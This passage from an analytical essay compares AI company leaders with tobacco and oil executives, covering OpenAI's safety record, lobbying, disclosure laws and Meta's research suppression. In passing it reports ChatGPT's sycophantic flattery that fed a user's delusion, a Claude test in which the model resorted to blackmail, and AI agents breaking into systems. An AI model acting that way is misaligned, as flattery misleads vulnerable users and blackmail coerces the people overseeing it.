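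This resembles Brown & Williamson's use of a confidentiality agreement against Jeffrey Wigand, its former head of research. But Brown & Williamson sued Wigand, while OpenAI backed down within days. The agreements show only that OpenAI wanted to prevent criticism, not that its former employees knew of a particular hidden danger. In June 2024, a group of current and former staff from AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to raise concerns. They wrote that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

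Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that most of the material in his memos accusing Altman of lying, including screenshots, came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He also said he hadn't checked some of the stories with the people involved. His testimony is therefore better evidence of what he believed in 2023 than of what Altman did.

After the board fired Altman as chief executive and then lost the fight over his return, new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that the firing "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". The company blamed a breakdown in trust and said that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Florida's lawyers, relying on a *New Yorker* article from April 2026, allege that WilmerHale never wrote a report. If so, outsiders have only OpenAI's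 summary of the investigation.

The allegation that Altman wrongly told the board a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 rests on press reports. Florida's lawyers give no source for it. Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Altman had claimed approval for three changes, and that Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found the panel had approved only one. Toner has said in a podcast that Altman misled the board about safety more than once. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, responded by pointing to WilmerHale's conclusion.

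If Hagey's account is right, this is serious, because the directors were supposed to supervise Altman and couldn't do so with false information. But he would have been hiding an incomplete review from his board, and nobody has shown that the unapproved features hurt anyone.

**Computing power for safety research.** In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spread over four years. Florida's lawyers, again citing the *New Yorker*, say the team got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power, mostly on its oldest machines.

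These two figures may not conflict as much as they seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The promise would then amount to 20 units, or five a year for four years. If the company was using 300 units a year by 2024, five units would be less than 2% of the total. OpenAI was growing quickly, so a promise based on its 2023 resources was bound to shrink as a share of the whole. Most people who read the announcement probably thought it promised more than that.

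When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He had told the board by email that OpenAI was putting products and revenue first, "with alignment and safety coming third". OpenAI tells the public that safety is "core to our mission", so Leike's email is one of the few known internal documents that directly contradict a public assurance. But it is one manager's opinion about priorities, which is harder to prove true or false than a laboratory result. Altman responded to Leike's public criticism by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

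Florida's lawyers describe ChatGPT's tendency to flatter and agree with users as a deliberate feature that keeps them talking. A *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The lawyers also cite Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages.

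OpenAI says its GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025 was a mistake. Within days, users complained of absurd flattery. The company withdrew the update and admitted that it had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". That May, it disclosed that some testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the launch, but managers had gone ahead because the measurements looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

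This is an embarrassing admission, and OpenAI volunteered it within about a week. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, and Brooks's delusion developed in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so the flattery was a broader problem than one bad update. No public document shows what OpenAI's managers knew about its effect on vulnerable people before those cases, which is the important question for a court.

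In October 2025, two months after Raine's parents sued, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT made them suicidal, since many people have such thoughts anyway. But OpenAI published it, and a tobacco company in 1960 would probably not have published an estimate of how many of its customers had lung cancer.

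Anthropic has also disclosed that a version of Claude resorted to blackmail in a test, and that criminals and suspected Chinese government hackers misused its models. But *City AM* cites a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. A company that publishes its own test results still chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, so outside access is a better check than self-reporting.

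### Lobbying and research

Another test of a warning is whether the company supports laws that would address the danger. OpenAI's record is poor. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, arguing that Congress should set the rules. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

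He may have changed his mind, and it is reasonable to prefer one national law to fifty state ones. But Congress hadn't passed a national law, and in 2025 Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict state regulation.

In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect AI developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people use the technology.

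The bill would not have protected OpenAI from the Raine family's lawsuit, because one death falls far below the bill's threshold. It would have protected the company from liability for the kind of disaster its leaders warn about, if ordinary carelessness caused it. One argument for this trade is that developers would have to publish information they might otherwise keep private. But someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely would normally want the people who could cause it to have more reason to be careful. Anthropic opposed the bill.

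Anthropic's lobbying is generally closer to its warnings. Rogelberg reports that it gave $20 million to a political group that favours AI safety rules and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. In a mid-2026 essay, Amodei called for compulsory testing by outside experts and said the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* adds that his company promised "substantial financial backing" for bills on testing.

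Anthropic had been more cautious earlier. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, but didn't know exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. LeCun would say that strict rules suit a rich company whose smaller rivals can't afford to comply. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, which sells some of the most capable models and would have to submit them for testing.

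Tobacco companies also shaped what scientists studied, and AI companies are in a strong position to do the same. Industry produced 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who compared technology companies with tobacco companies in 2021, looked at computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology firms.

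Funding alone doesn't show that anyone distorted the results. A 2025 study by Ilan Strauss and colleagues is more informative because it looked at what researchers chose to study. It covered 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. Company researchers increasingly worked on testing models and making them behave as intended before release. They paid less attention to what happened once people were using the models, and the study found significant gaps in research on subjects such as medical use, misinformation and addictive features.

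That pattern is consistent with the charge that companies are more comfortable with future dangers than with present ones. It also has an innocent explanation, since people who build models naturally study how to build them. Doctors in the 1950s could study lung cancer without the cigarette companies' help, but outside scientists can't easily fill the gap in AI research because the AI companies hold the records of users' conversations with chatbots.

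The Council for Tobacco Research paid for projects meant to produce favourable results. Nothing comparable has come to light at an AI company. The closest report came in December 2025, when *Wired* wrote that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team partly because they thought it had become reluctant to publish unwelcome findings about jobs. OpenAI said it had expanded the team's work.

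### The five elements compared

| Element | Tobacco | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Companies' own scientists established the harm, and a judge found that senior executives knew. | Exxon's managers had good forecasts from 1977, though the worst harm lay decades ahead. | Several leaders openly say they fear catastrophe. What they knew about harm to individual users is mostly unproven. |
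| Public denial | Executives denied the harm for decades. | Exxon's chief executive and its advertisements cast doubt on the science until the 2000s. | Leaders disagree about catastrophe, but several warn of it. Florida alleges false assurances about ChatGPT's safety for teenagers. |
| Reliance | Many smokers believed the denials, but individuals struggled to prove it in court. | Hard to show, because the science was public and people needed fuel. | Parents may have relied on assurances about safety. Nobody can claim that Altman hid his fear of extinction. |
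| Harm | Smoking has killed millions of people. | Warming is doing damage, but nobody can trace a given loss to one company's fuel. | Families blame chatbots for several deaths, and AI agents have broken into computer systems. The catastrophe has not happened. |
| Proof from inside documents | Tens of millions of pages | Several thousand documents | A diary, emails, memos and secrecy agreements, mostly about money, control and honesty among colleagues |

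## Would blaming AI leaders change what their companies do?

Blaming AI leaders is most likely to work when critics name a specific practice that those leaders can fix. It is much less likely to slow the race to build more capable AI, because a successor or rival would face the same pressure to continue. It could also backfire, because companies have a reason to issue fewer warnings and do less safety research if lawyers can use both against them.

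### Would leaders stop warning?

Axios predicts that AI companies' lawyers will "push hard to tone down the candor", and calls this "the rational legal move". Plaintiffs can use a company's warnings as evidence that it knew of the risks, so a competitor that kept its fears to itself would look better in court. If the lawyers succeed, a campaign modelled on those against tobacco executives would lead AI leaders to keep quiet about risks, as tobacco executives did.

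The incentive to go quiet is weaker than it looks for public speeches. Altman can't take back what he wrote in 2015, so he would gain little by going quiet now. Silence also has legal risks, because customers and investors can sue a company that fails to warn them. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend vague warnings. A company might keep saying that AI could be dangerous, but stop saying that a particular model had helped a tester plan a cyberattack. Regulators would then lose the specific warnings, which are much more useful to them.

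It would be worse if companies stopped looking for problems. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, showed that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company stopped him from publishing the work and closed his laboratory in 1984. He later testified that a manager had told him the results would hurt the company in litigation. In her findings on suppressed research, reproduced in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009), Judge Kessler gave avoiding regulation as another motive.

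The tobacco companies were already denying that smoking was dangerous, so their lawyers had a false claim to defend. Meta is a closer comparison for AI companies, because in 2021 it employed researchers to find out how its products harmed people.

### What Meta did after the leaks

On 14 September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* described leaked Meta research on teenage girls, 32% of whom reported that Instagram made things worse when they were already unhappy with their bodies. The next day Mark Zuckerberg emailed his top executives to ask whether "we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". He complained that Apple didn't seem to study such problems and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". The email became public in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, according to *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a Verge article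 reposted by Digitpatrox.

Javier Olivan, then a vice president, replied that continuing the research was "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to problems clearly correlated with the use of Meta's products. Another executive, Guy Rosen, set out options ranging from centralising the research teams to disbanding them. The executives chose to centralise them, a fairly mild response.

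Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, gave a much harsher account of what followed. In the *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) to a Senate subcommittee, he said that Meta assigned lawyers to researchers on sensitive subjects and required the lawyers' approval at every stage. In his first studies of Meta's virtual reality headsets, 44% of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. Meta then removed questions about emotional harm from his research because, he said, it considered the answers too "risky" to know. Another former Meta researcher, Cayce Savage (2025), told senators that lawyers had prevented some studies and edited others to obscure the findings.

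Meta denied that its lawyers edited results and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replied in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies. He thought the number meant little if lawyers had removed the questions most likely to reveal harm.

Some internal messages support the researchers. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of D.C. Superior Court ordered Meta to hand over four documents in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Two describe lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. Another describes efforts to block or redesign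 research because of the lawsuits.

Attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents, because Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used this advice to further a crime, fraud or other misconduct. She stressed that she had not decided whether Meta had done so. Meta said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

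Other judges have been less willing to make companies disclose their lawyers' advice. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge refused to do so in a dispute over messages in which Meta's lawyers urged changes to a slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The District of Columbia's appeals court let Williams's order stand in July, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026).

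Meta's history therefore supports the silence objection. Leaks and lawsuits seem to have given lawyers more control over the company's research without ending it. One of Meta's senior data analysts told a Tennessee jury that the leak had shown such research should stay private because outsiders would misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). But the leak was so damaging partly because Meta had kept the findings to itself, and a company that published its research as it went along would have less to fear from a leak.

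### Making disclosure compulsory

The best reply to the objection that blame would make companies keep quiet is to make disclosure compulsory. If every developer has to publish the same information, lawyers can't advise a company to keep quiet, and an honest company doesn't lose out to a secretive one.

Bommasani and colleagues drew a similar lesson from tobacco in June 2025. They noted that tobacco companies lobbied for a single mild line on cigarette packs and fought stronger warnings, including a proposed South Dakota law that would have required a skull and crossbones. They concluded that transparency is not enough without independent checks, because a company can distort how the public interprets the evidence.

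Disclosure can also protect a company, as warning labels on cigarette packs protected tobacco companies when smokers sued. An AI company might use a published safety report in the same way, particularly if the law let it choose how to describe the danger.

Bommasani and colleagues draw a less convincing lesson from oil. They argue that independent assessment of the companies' climate research could have led to better policy, but equally good forecasts from outside the industry were already public. The argument works better for AI, because outsiders can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. In a 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite, major AI developers averaged 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects once in use.

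They also expect disclosure to help careful companies in court, because a developer could point to good practices that outsiders had verified. If they are right, lawyers would have a reason to recommend disclosure. They caution that AI companies' motives may differ from those of tobacco and oil companies.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a disclosure law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As enacted, it requires them to:

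- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them;
- report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- let employees raise concerns anonymously, and not retaliate against those responsible for safety who report a serious danger.

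The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on them. This nearly outlaws what the tobacco companies did, but only for catastrophes, which the law defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would not have required OpenAI to disclose anything about ChatGPT's effect on one suicidal teenager. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for such large companies. A developer that learned to build powerful models with less computing power could also fall outside the law.

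SB 53 doesn't require outside audits either, but two companies have since let outside assessors in voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

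Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banks' resident examiners. But bank examiners work for government agencies that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. Banking regulators also keep most examination reports secret, so a bank can reveal a problem to an examiner without exposing it to people who might sue. METR's freedom to publish makes its work more useful to the public, but it also gives a company worried about lawsuits more reason to withhold information.

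Disclosure rules can't fix research that a company has designed to find nothing. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes court documents about Meta's plan to turn academics against the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who has linked social media to poor mental health. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026), Cailin O'Connor, who studies how technology companies influence science, is more worried by explicit plans for biased studies in the same documents. An assessor who reads only the finished report could easily miss such bias, but would have a better chance of noticing it if present when researchers choose their questions.

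### Would a new chief executive act differently?

Even if blame doesn't silence AI leaders, it may not change much. AI companies compete for customers, researchers and investors, and a leader who slows down may lose them to a company that doesn't. On this view, if blame drove Altman out of OpenAI, his successor would make the same decisions. None of the seven tobacco executives who testified in 1994 kept his post for long, but their successors were slow to change the industry's position.

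Suppose the leading AI company stops developing new models for six months while its nearest rival, two months behind, keeps working at the same speed. The rival catches up after two months and then moves ahead, so the six-month pause delays the most capable AI by only two months. Even that delay may not be worthwhile if the rival is less careful.

A popular leader can be hard to remove. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. He was back as chief executive within five days. Driving out a leader can also create a competitor. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, partly because he disagreed with its direction, and helped found Anthropic.

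Research on ordinary companies also suggests that replacing a chief executive often matters less than people expect. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) examined companies whose chief executives left for reasons outside the company's control, such as death or illness. Policies such as investment and debt changed no more than usual after these departures, but changed more after others, including dismissals. One likely explanation is that directors who want a new policy choose someone to carry it out. Replacing Altman would therefore matter less if OpenAI's directors only wanted the bad headlines to stop than if they wanted the company to be more careful.

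Founders may be an exception, because some have far more power than an ordinary chief executive. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't overrule him. His 2021 email also shows that competition didn't dictate his approach to research, since he wrote that Apple, YouTube and Meta had made different choices about how much to study the harm on their platforms. Liggett faced much the same market as the other tobacco companies, yet it broke with them and admitted that smoking causes cancer.

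Competition also matters less for many of the practices that critics complain about. If OpenAI spends another month testing how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers, the teenagers who use it are probably safer, whatever Google does. A few might switch to a rival's chatbot, but most would not notice the delay. Lobbying is a good target too, because a safety law that binds every developer puts OpenAI at much less of a disadvantage than a precaution it takes alone. Altman can't easily blame competition if his company opposes such a law.

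### Does bad publicity work?

The best evidence that shaming companies can change their behaviour comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that had broken safety rules. Its offices generally did this only when the penalty reached a cutoff, typically $40,000. The economist Matthew Johnson used the cutoff as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). A factory facing a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one facing $39,000, except that OSHA generally publicised only the larger penalty.

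Johnson found that after a press release about one employer, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as a single press release.

That is a very large effect for a cheap measure, but it may not carry over to AI. OSHA publicised official findings that an employer had broken a known rule, so other employers knew what to fix. AI executives who read an attack on Altman may not know what to change. Also, Johnson studied press releases about companies rather than campaigns against the people who run them.

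His evidence suggested that employers worried mainly about how their workers would respond. This could make AI companies unusually sensitive to publicity, since they depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find other jobs. But in 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to get Altman back.

Evidence on naming individuals is mixed. Some American states publish the names of people who owe taxes. In *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Ugo Troiano (2018) sent letters to 34,334 of these people and randomly varied how strongly each letter reminded the recipient of the public list. The stronger reminder led more people who owed less than $2,500 to pay, but had no significant effect on those who owed more.

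People with small tax debts are very different from technology billionaires, but it makes sense that shame is more likely to work when putting things right is cheap. Adding parental controls costs OpenAI little, whereas giving up its place among the leading AI developers could cost it most of its value.

### The case for moral stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that people who fear AI could wipe out humanity should treat those who build it as doing something evil, and say so. He thinks abstract arguments about risk are too weak, because people usually stop a dangerous activity only after they come to see it as shameful.

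Miller expects that stigma would lead talented researchers to move to other kinds of computing, investors to sell their stakes in AI companies, and suppliers to refuse the companies' business. It would also make it easier for governments to pass and enforce strict laws. He points out that public revulsion helped bring about bans on chemical weapons and human cloning. He thinks AI researchers are especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to prestige and have little experience of being disliked. He rejects violence because he thinks it almost always damages the cause it is meant to serve.

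One weakness of the comparison with cloning is that few people had a use for a human clone, while hundreds of millions use chatbots. Tobacco is a closer precedent, because campaigners made a popular industry disreputable. But they combined the stigma with taxes, lawsuits and smoking bans.

Other people who share Miller's fears worry that his approach would damage their credibility. Most of the public can't judge whether AI might cause human extinction, so they rely on experts, and the best-known experts include the people Miller wants to stigmatise. Campaigners often quote the 2023 extinction statement because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. If campaigners persuade the public that these men are villains, people may also stop believing the warnings these men signed. Tobacco campaigners never had this problem, because they relied on the Surgeon General, not Philip Morris, to say that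 smoking was deadly.

But public concern doesn't depend entirely on chief executives, since hundreds of academics signed the same statement. People may also believe an admission from someone they distrust if it seems to go against that person's interests. The credibility problem is worse for campaigners who call the leaders liars than for those who say the leaders are telling the truth about the danger and should act on it.

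Stigma could also first drive out the researchers who care most about whether their work is ethical, some of whom would otherwise have argued for more caution. Miller would presumably answer that an industry that loses enough skilled people has to slow down. That might be true if thousands left, but if only a few dozen did, the companies could replace them and end up less careful.

### The attack on Altman's home

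In April 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside, according to a criminal complaint described in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre project, and left a note that read "no data centers".

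Altman responded that day with a blog post that included a photograph of his husband and baby. He wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and said he welcomed good-faith criticism, but he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, condemned the violence but found Altman's appeal unconvincing. Altman and other AI chiefs had spent a decade warning that AI threatened humanity's existence, so they had little reason to be surprised when people believed them. The columnist also argued that people are much less likely to turn to violence if they think they can control AI companies through votes and laws, and that OpenAI had repeatedly fought such laws. It had also sent a sheriff to the home of a campaigner for SB 53 with a subpoena, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was influencing its critics.

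The attack doesn't show that criticism of Altman causes violence. The complaint contains only allegations, and a disturbed person could have taken the idea from AI leaders' own warnings as easily as from their critics. The Indianapolis councillor wasn't a famous AI executive. But blaming a global danger on one recognisable man increases the risk that somebody will try to hurt him or his family. It can also damage the campaign, because an executive whose home has just been firebombed can reasonably ask all his critics to soften their language, even those who only want him to answer questions under oath.

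Campaigners can lower this risk by focusing on documented decisions and leaving out a leader's home and family. The anti-smoking campaign "truth" was even more cautious and hid the faces of the tobacco employees it filmed.
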